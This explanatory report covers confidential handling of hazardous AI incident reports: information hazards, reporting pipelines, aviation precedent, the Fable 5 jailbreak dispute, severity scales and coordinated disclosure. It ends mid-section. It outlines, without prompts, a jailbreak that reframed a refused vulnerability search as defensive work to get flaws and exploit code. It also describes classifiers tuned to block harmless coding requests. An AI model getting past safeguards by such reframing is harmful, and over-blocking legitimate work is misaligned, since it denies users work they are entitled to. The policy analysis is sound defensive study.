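# Handling hazardous technical details in confidential AI incident reports

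## What makes an AI incident report hazardous

An AI incident report describes an AI failure, misuse or near miss to a body that can act on it or learn from it, such as a regulator, a non-profit, an industry forum or the company that built the model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts an event as an incident if it harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. Developers use incident reports to fix faults, and other companies can use them to check whether their own systems fail in the same way.

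Most reports can circulate freely once names are removed. A report that a chatbot produced a false legal citation, for example, doesn't help anyone cause harm. In a few reports, though, the details that explain the failure would also let a reader repeat it on purpose. The clearest case is a jailbreak (a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards) used to extract knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Whoever handles that report has to decide who may see which parts, what to cut before passing it on, and how long to keep the withheld parts secret.

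### An example report

Suppose a contractor who tests chatbots for safety finds a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The contractor tries it with a question about chemical weapons, and the model returns several pages of what looks like advice on making them. The contractor writes everything down in a nine-part report and sends it to a reporting body.

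| Part | Content in the example | What an investigator does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The contractor's name, employer and contact details | Asks follow-up questions |
| Model version | The exact name and version | Tests the same system |
| Date | The day the contractor found the jailbreak | Searches for earlier use by others |
| Area of harm | Chemical weapons | Picks the right specialist |
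| General type of technique | One sentence naming the family of methods | Works out which safeguard failed |
| Exact prompts | Everything the contractor typed | Reproduces the failure, then tests the fix |
| Full outputs | The pages of chemical text | Has a specialist judge the danger |
| Logs | The whole session, including the model's intermediate reasoning | Reconstructs the order of events |
| Fix | What the developer changed afterwards | Helps other developers make the same change |

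Current proposals for AI incident reports cover much the same information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) offers a template with fields for the reporter, the dates, the model version, the system's behaviour, its safeguards, the impact and the suspected causes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, adds the full message history and all of the model's reasoning text for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The template from Sidhu and colleagues has no field for marking content as hazardous.

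The dangerous parts are the prompts and the outputs. The outputs help with one kind of weapon, and a correct recipe stays dangerous even if the developer changes the model. The prompts are universal, so they also work on other forbidden topics, including ones the contractor never tried, but a developer can change the model so that they stop working.

How much the outputs matter depends on their uplift, which is how much they add to what a person could already do by other means. Text that solves a step at which amateurs usually fail adds a lot, unlike text that repeats a chemistry textbook. The contractor probably lacks the specialist knowledge needed to tell the two apart.

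### Hazards of data, ideas and attention

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The chemical text may well be wrong, and a wrong recipe falls outside this definition, though it may still hurt whoever tries it. The prompts meet the definition whether or not the recipe is right, because it is true that typing them gets past the safeguards.

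Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the form in which the information is transmitted. Three of his six forms are directly relevant to incident reports.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The example's outputs are a data hazard if they are correct, and so are its exact prompts. Logs are easy to overlook because they look like routine technical records, but they also contain the prompts and outputs.

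An *idea hazard* can exist without such detail, because a well-prepared reader may need only the general idea to work out the rest. Sometimes just showing that something is possible helps, as the first nuclear bomb did. The general type of technique is an idea hazard. The statement that a universal jailbreak exists for a certain model version is also one, because an attacker who had given up on that model now knows that the search can succeed.

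An *attention hazard* arises even when the reader could have found everything in public sources. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible routes, and pointing out the promising ones shortens the search. A report that lists a model version next to an area of harm does this. Bostrom notes that the better defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. A public table ranking models by how often they gave way to questions about weapons would help both safety researchers and attackers.

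Redaction, which means removing or generalising parts of a report before someone else sees it, works well for hiding data but much less well for avoiding attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable. If a published report names the model but blacks out the prompts, an attacker learns that there are prompts worth finding.

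Almost any sentence about a failure creates a slight idea hazard or attention hazard, so a reporting body that treated every such sentence like step-by-step instructions could publish almost nothing. Bostrom thinks it is often best to ignore an information hazard because the benefits of the information are so much larger. It seems reasonable to be strict about data hazards and to judge idea and attention hazards case by case, based mainly on whether the technique is new.

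### From intake to publication

A report can pass through six stages: intake, triage, storage, sharing, aggregation and publication. At each stage, the hazardous parts can leak, but someone can also remove them.

Leaks can start at intake. If a free-text box asks what the system did, the contractor may paste in the whole exchange, leaving the hazardous details in an ordinary mailbox. The easiest safeguard is at intake too, where the form could ask the contractor to leave out the prompts and outputs, note that they exist, and wait for a secure channel. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a similar split, in which the report includes the exact system version and non-sensitive settings, and developers give investigators further material on request. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also raises the possibility that attackers will file false reports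 to distract regulators from real incidents.

At triage, someone has to judge how serious the report is. A generalist can see that a safeguard failed but can't estimate uplift, so at least one chemist must see the outputs. The chemist doesn't need the prompts, and the engineers who repair the safeguard need little of the chemistry. Splitting the report this way applies the need-to-know rule, under which people see sensitive material only if their task requires it, whatever their rank or trustworthiness. Reporting bodies may use AI agents for some of this reading, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that attackers could exploit weaknesses in those agents to make them disclose what they process.

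Storing incident records in one place concentrates the hazard. Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to have an agent's full context in a tamper-proof format, because manipulated material may vanish after the incident. A central body that collected such records from many companies would hold a library of working jailbreaks, which would make it an attractive target. Sidhu and colleagues recommend role-based access to monitoring logs and a record of who opened them. Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the evidence someone must log to reconstruct an incident from the information a report discloses. This distinction allows a further safeguard, in which the developer keeps the full session log and the report records only that it exists.

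When the reporting body shares the report with other developers, it can't easily cut the prompts, because those developers need them, or something close to them, to test their own models. Developers often can't fix a failure from a description too vague to reproduce it. The chemical text is much easier to withhold. Each new recipient increases the risk that the prompts will leak, because more staff can read them and more mailboxes hold them.

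Aggregation combines many reports into counts, rates or themes so that no single report is visible. This removes all prompts and outputs, but it can still leak information about individual reports. Suppose a reporting body publishes a category only once it has received five reports in that category, and an attacker files four invented ones. If the category then appears, the attacker knows that somebody else has filed a report in it. Pustozerova and colleagues describe this kind of attack, in which someone uses crafted reports and public totals to uncover a competitor's incident. Broader categories make the attack harder but the totals less informative.

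Publication is the only stage that can't be reversed. Prompts and outputs should be removed before then, at least while they still work. The remaining decision is how much of the general idea to publish.

### Three reasons for secrecy

People may want to keep part of a report secret to protect the reporter, a company's trade secrets or the public. Each aim requires hiding different parts from different people, and treating these aims as the same causes much confusion.

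Protecting the reporter means hiding their name, their employer and any detail that could let a colleague identify them. Without that protection, a contractor who fears dismissal may stay silent. Companies also hesitate to report incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that an incident report can damage a company's reputation and suggests that confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make companies less reluctant.

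Exposing trade secrets is a separate risk. Bostrom uses the term *intellectual property hazard* for the risk that a rival obtains a firm's intellectual property and so weakens the firm's competitive position. In the example, that property would include the model's design and the internal workings of its safeguards. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who provokes an incident in a system subject to a reporting duty solely so that the resulting report will expose confidential information.

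Protecting the public means keeping a report's prompts and outputs from people who would misuse them. Bostrom calls this risk an *enemy hazard*, in which information makes an enemy or potential enemy stronger.

The aims of confidentiality conflict most over whether to inform rival developers. A company protecting its trade secrets would show a rival nothing, but someone protecting the public would tell that rival early because its model may have the same flaw. How long details should stay confidential also varies. The contractor's name may need protection for a whole career, while the prompts become much less dangerous once every affected developer has fixed the flaw. If a reporting body marks the entire report "confidential", every part gets the strictest treatment that any part needs.

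Some details fall under two aims. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a separate annex for a company's defences against its own staff, such as access rules, monitoring and vetting, because a malicious insider could exploit a detailed description of them. The "fix" in the example report is similar. A precise account of what a filter now catches helps a reader work out what it misses, and the developer may also regard the filter as a trade secret.

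This overlap makes public safety a convenient excuse for withholding information. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards can become a cover for selective openness. It proposes, for research results, that a committee with outside members sign a form for each restriction. The form first covers who could misuse the material, how and at what scale, which a company that merely wanted to avoid embarrassment would struggle to answer. It also covers how plausible and how large the harm is, whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure applies, and when the committee will reconsider.

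### What aviation removes from a report

People who design AI incident reporting often look to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report their own mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and penalizes violations, pays for the system but does not operate it. The FAA generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations that people report in time. ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

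In the procedure described in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If they see a hazard, they can alert an organisation with the power to correct it, without naming the reporter. Analysts give standard codes to reports that merit fuller analysis, and may telephone the reporter for clarification. Staff then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and address, enter the coded record in a database and destroy the original. The database is public and includes the reporters' own narratives, without identifying details. Anyone can export up to 10,000 records at a time through NASA's *ASRS Database Online*.

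This procedure leaves technical details in place, as one alert shows. A flight crew found that an arrival chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of the correct 3,000. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, reproduces the chart publisher's reply, in which "ZZZ" replaces the name of the arrival. Both altitudes remain, as they should, since the alert is meant to report the error. NASA describes the analyst's task as removing whatever could identify the reporter while "retaining the pertinent details".

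U.S. law makes the same distinction for voluntary safety reports held by the FAA itself. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* bars the agency from releasing these reports to the public but exempts "de-identified" material, which it defines solely by the removal of information likely to reveal who submitted the report.

An analyst who treated the contractor's report this way would delete the name and employer, perhaps make the date less specific, and keep the prompts and the chemical text as pertinent details. Anyone could then download a working jailbreak from the public database.

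This works in aviation because most reports describe honest errors, and a detail such as a misprinted altitude is of little use to a saboteur. NASA also excludes accidents and crimes, such as hijackings and bomb threats, from its promise of confidentiality, and forwards those reports to the responsible agencies with the names attached. AI incident reporting can protect reporters as aviation does, but it needs a second check for hazardous content, by people with different expertise.

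AI reporting bodies can't avoid this difficulty by publishing only totals without losing much of the reports' value. Charles Billings, who helped develop the ASRS model, held that incident reports are useful when people study the narratives closely "in all their contextual richness", and that counting adverse events yields much less. Hooey, the system's director, still quotes the remark.

### Sharing too widely and too narrowly

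A reporting body can enable misuse by sharing the contractor's report too widely, for instance by circulating the prompts before the developer has fixed the model. But if too few developers see the report, others may repeat the failure.

The second error is the reason the ASRS exists. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Hooey recounts that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, which told its other pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

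An AI developer that quietly repaired its own model after the contractor's report would be in United's position, because the same prompts might work on a competitor's model the following month. This error is also harder to notice than the first. People are likely to blame whoever leaks a jailbreak, but nobody can count the accidents that a warning would have prevented, so officials who fear blame have a reason to prefer secrecy.

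The TWA crew needed to know the place, the wording of the clearance and the altitude at which the danger began. They did not need the United pilots' names, and United could have shared the other details at almost no risk. But with the jailbreak, the details that other developers most need are themselves hazardous. This is the argument for tiered access, which divides material by hazard and gives each level to a different, smaller group of people.

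## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led the U.S. government to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of the model's safeguards. No agency was permanently responsible for receiving such reports and judging how serious they were. Anthropic and the government spent the next two and a half weeks disagreeing about how dangerous the jailbreak was, while almost nobody else could read the evidence.

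### From release to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who gets slightly past this "safety margin" should still be some distance from anything dangerous.

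Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 within days. The model refused a direct request to look for security flaws in some code, but it identified several when the researchers reworded the request as routine defensive work. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with the events as saying that Amazon shared a report with officials that night. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

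On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that it did not describe. A Commerce Department letter at 5:21 p.m. imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

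The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks were at an impasse by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let a set of U.S. organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier.

### Who had the written report

Very few people read Amazon's report during the dispute, and for some of them the date on which they received it is uncertain.

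| Date | Who had the written report | What others knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon, and the government by that night | Amazon had told Anthropic of the finding |
| June 12–13 | Also Anthropic and one outside expert, Katie Moussouris | The public had Anthropic's short description |
| June 15 | The same four parties | The public had a fuller description from Moussouris |
| June 30 | The same four parties, after a joint review by Anthropic, Amazon and the government | The public had Anthropic's test results |

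Anthropic first responded publicly on June 12 with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. In it, the company said it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It also said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. That phrase could give the impression that Anthropic had seen nothing in writing, but it described only what officials had provided.

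Still, the complaint had some substance, because the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic had to guess which document officials were relying on and whether they had others. Several companies had called the government, so Anthropic couldn't safely assume that Amazon's report was the whole case. Accounts also differ on where the document came from. A passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes calls it the White House's report, whereas Moussouris describes it as research by a third party.

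Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the controls. Anthropic sent her the paper privately and asked for her opinion, and she says the company didn't pay her. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggests that her involvement inflamed tensions because the administration regarded her as a partisan Democrat. A developer that picks its own reviewer during a dispute will probably face similar objections, however good the reviewer is. It would be easier to agree on a list of reviewers beforehand.

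### Two accounts of the danger

The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". The source's credibility was a good reason to take the report seriously, but it was weak evidence about uplift. Officials also thought that Anthropic had responded badly. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had done either.

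Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It said on June 12 that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It later tested this more fully and found that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

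These results are the strongest public evidence about the report's severity. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in the answer, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat the comparison. The company's first statement did not mention the exploit code, which seems to have worried Amazon most. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said they centred on the model's ability to write "proofs of concept", code that shows a flaw can be exploited. Security teams use such code to understand and repair flaws, and attackers can use it as a starting point.

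Moussouris largely agreed with Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts that test whether a repair works. She considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because a model that can't find a flaw can't repair it, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

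Moussouris was partly right about the fix. Anthropic did train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the company acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the model returned, she complained that it was still slowing defenders down. Anthropic had thus made the model less useful to legitimate users to block something it considered close to harmless.

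The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards before and after this change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This favourable assessment came from inside the department that had imposed the controls, though Anthropic made it public. It doesn't establish how dangerous Amazon's technique was, because it covers the safeguards as a whole, and very strong safeguards can still have one serious hole.

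Anthropic and the officials may have been judging different things. Anthropic looked at what this technique had extracted from Fable 5. Officials seem to have worried more about the abilities that the safeguards block, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model and a small gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, it hardly matters that a weaker model can find the same flaws, and the useful test would be whether variations on the technique could reach the more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of those abilities and that, as of June 30, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

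The report may not have been the government's only reason for the order either. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to S&P Global, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks.

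### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

AI developers had no common scale for rating jailbreaks like the one software security has for rating flaws. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one that it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it would need changes before it could apply to the contractor's chemical weapons report.

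An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
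| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is the scale's name for uplift, and the assessor scores it first. If it is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, however easy or widespread the technique is. The output also scores lower if much of it is wrong, because the attacker has to supply the expertise to pick out the useful parts.

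Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and experience with language models an attacker would need to turn a jailbreak into a working attack, assuming they already have the recipe for it. A jailbreak that produces expert-level hacking advice could still score low on this measure if only a very skilled prompter can make it work.

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which is a floor for the final rating. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to rate a jailbreak higher: it produced one exceptionally dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to stop it; or it becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks. The floor prevents a developer from lowering an unwelcome rating after the scoring is done. It offers less protection if the developer chooses the scores itself,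 since a questionably low score on one axis would lower the floor.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its three examples, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw that month, when, by assumption, no other tool could do so. These get the more severe ratings. In the third, someone jailbreaks a present-day model into finding the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing each time, but a rating needs a date because what an attacker could do without the model changes. If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, Amazon's technique would also score zero or close to it on capability gain, and a score of zero would make it CJS-0.

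The discoverability axis makes a jailbreak's level depend partly on how people handle the report. A technique scores zero on this axis while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks once it is public. This makes some sense, because a jailbreak that three people know about is less of an immediate threat than one on a public forum. But it means that a reporting body can't treat the level as a fixed property of the jailbreak when deciding how much secrecy the report needs. A low level might reflect the secrecy already in place, and relaxing that secrecy would raise it.

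The rule is also unclear for simple techniques. Anthropic gives full marks to anything so easy to find that it is effectively public, but zero to anything that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A simple technique in a confidential report fits both descriptions. Amazon's report was an example, since Moussouris considered its requests ordinary ones that defenders make every day. Full marks seem right in such cases, because a reporter's discretion doesn't stop someone else from finding the same technique. Recording two levels for each confidential report, one for the present and one for after a leak, would also help whoever decides on access see how much depends on secrecy.

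### A standing government process

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a rival set of criteria. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes judging jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of these resemble Anthropic's axes. Unlocks, much like capability gain, covers how dangerous the extracted material is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. Universality corresponds to breadth but extends across domains, so a jailbreak that works for both hacking and biological weapons counts as worse than one that works only for hacking. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, which combines discoverability with part of ease of weaponization.

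Depth, which has no counterpart in the CJS scale, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that keep working through a longer conversation or a long AI agent task. The difference matters because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to longer agentic work.

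Diffusion, like discoverability, depends on how people handle a report, but CNAS draws a finer distinction, between a published technique and a published prompt. This is close to Bostrom's division between idea hazards and data hazards, and it would let an assessor give partial credit for redacting the exact prompt.

The larger difference is that Anthropic offers a scale for developers to use when talking to each other and to governments, whereas CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process. The agencies would receive each new jailbreak, reproduce it along with variants, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity. They would then coordinate what different parts of the government learn and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the danger. Higher ratings would bring stronger responses, ranging from an ordinary patch to identity checks on users to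 cutting off public access.

This process would have given both sides evidence they lacked in June. Testing other models would have checked Anthropic's claim that the results were nothing special, and testing variants would have addressed the government's apparent worry about what else the technique might make possible. But the agencies would accumulate working jailbreaks, with the risks of storing them in one place. They would also control disclosure, which is uncomfortable when another part of the same government is in a dispute with the developer. CNAS says the process would inform the government's decisions but not determine them.

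### What the clearinghouse is for

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed an executive order creating an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but its job isn't to handle reports like Amazon's. Section 2(d) of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury Secretary to form, within 30 days, a voluntary body that coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirms the ones it finds and organises the distribution of patches. The section covers flaws in the software that AI models examine and doesn't mention jailbreaks of the models themselves.

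If Fable 5 had found a new flaw in a bank's software during Amazon's tests, the flaw would have belonged in the clearinghouse, but there would have been no obvious place to send the prompts that got the model to find it. Another section of the order sets up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to AI models, for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners, and expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The export controls relied on other powers, and one person described their effect to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

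The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. It can coordinate repairs but does not order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The lack of detail on data protection is worrying because the clearinghouse collects flaws before anyone has fixed them.

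On August 17 the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had a reporting tool in place. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes it as a way to spot duplicate reports and help validate them. A day later, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

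The main change for jailbreaks since June is that Anthropic has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing and take part in the clearinghouse. It has also opened a channel for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks.

### Did restricting the report prevent misuse?

Secrecy probably prevented very little misuse in this case. Anthropic outlined the technique publicly on June 12, and Moussouris described it more precisely within three days. By then the shutdown had made Fable 5 unavailable, and the new classifier protected it once it came back. Secrecy could have mattered only in the short period between Amazon's discovery and the Friday night shutdown, when the model was online and unrepaired. An embargo similarly protects software while its makers prepare a fix.

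Keeping Amazon's report secret could do even less to prevent misuse of other models, which stayed online throughout. If Anthropic's tests are right, those models could do the same work without a jailbreak, so an attacker using them would not have needed the report.

The restrictions made it harder for outsiders to judge the risk. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed. They had good general reasons, such as the known abilities of other models, but could not check whether the report contained something worse. Two weeks into the dispute, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

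Secrecy alone does not explain why the government and Anthropic disagreed, since both had a report, almost certainly the same one. They had no common scale, they distrusted each other after an earlier fight over military use of Claude, and officials may have had other evidence about Mythos. Wider access to Amazon's paper would not have removed any of these obstacles.

The most useful evidence, a list of other models that can produce the same result, was also the safest to share because it contained no prompts or exploit code. Such a list does more to establish uplift than the report itself. A reporting body could restrict the report to a few testers and publish the list within days if weaker models can do the same. If they can't, the list would itself be an attention hazard, and the body would have to limit it to the developers and officials who need it.

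## Software flaws kept secret until fixed: the PHP case of October 2026

Software security has an established routine, called coordinated disclosure, for handling details that are dangerous until someone acts on them. The person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and the public learns of it later. The agreed period of silence in between is called the embargo. In October 2026, word of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, got out a day before the fix.

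### How coordinated disclosure works

A typical case goes through six steps.

1. **Private report.** The finder describes the flaw to the software's maker, usually with code that demonstrates it.
2. **Confirmation.** The maker reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and reserves a number for it in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
3. **Notice to affected vendors.** The maker or a coordinator warns other companies whose products contain the same code.
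4. **Embargo.** Everyone who knows agrees to stay silent until a set date.
5. **Patch.** The maker writes and tests a repair. Distributors, who package the software for users, prepare their own copies so that all of them can release it together.
6. **Public advisory.** The maker publishes the patch with a notice that lists the affected versions, the severity and any temporary protection.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University often coordinates disclosure. The U.S. defence research agency DARPA set it up in November 1988, shortly after the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. It helps when a finder can't get an answer from a vendor or when a flaw affects many vendors. By default it publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists, though it may move the date in unusual cases. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks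 for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor does so in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the patch.

These deadlines exist because a vendor without one can leave its customers exposed indefinitely. They also mean the finder will sometimes publish a flaw that nobody has fixed.

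### The Traffic Light Protocol

People who share details under embargo need a quick way to indicate how widely recipients may share them. Most use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security incident teams. Version 2.0, released in August 2022, has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
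|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients. At a meeting, that means the people present. They may not tell even their own colleagues. |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Members of the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Members of the recipient's organisation and its clients, again only those who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, including peers and partner organisations, but not through publicly accessible channels. If the source hasn't defined the community, it means the cybersecurity community. |
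| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to ordinary copyright rules |

The source chooses the label and can add further restrictions. A recipient who wants to share more widely needs the source's explicit permission.

The protocol binds people only because they agree to follow it. FIRST says the protocol is not a formal classification scheme, and nobody vets recipients before they get a message marked red. Someone who breaks the protocol may lose the group's trust, but faces no legal penalty unless a contract or law applies. Under the amber labels, each recipient also decides which colleagues need to know.

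The contractor from the example report could label the general type of technique green and the prompts amber-strict. Plain amber would be a poor choice for the prompts because an AI developer's clients may include thousands of businesses.

### Two years from first signs to a patch

The PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. Someone suggested that an attacker might exploit it, but nobody found a concrete way to do so.

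The security team drafted several repairs and couldn't choose between them. Each had a drawback, such as breaking older software or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus, and the effort stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure". A deadline might have forced a decision, but with no known attack, publishing an unfixed flaw in so much of the web would have been hard to justify.

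AI-assisted research then confirmed that attackers could exploit the flaw. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. On August 24, another security firm, Wiz, reported another way to attack, and OpenAI reported more ways on September 18. Calif has credited another researcher with the initial discovery, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

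Several teams thus found the same problem within two weeks. Attackers can use AI tools too, and an embargo does little good if they find the flaw themselves. This is a reason to keep embargoes short. AI also gives recipients more reports to sort through. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

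The repair still took time. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, dates the proposed fix to September 25 and its final version to October 18. The fix changed 390 files. The team planned to publish on October 22, 72 days after Calif's report, which is well over the CERT Coordination Center's default disclosure period but within Project Zero's 90 days.

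### Who knew, and how word got out

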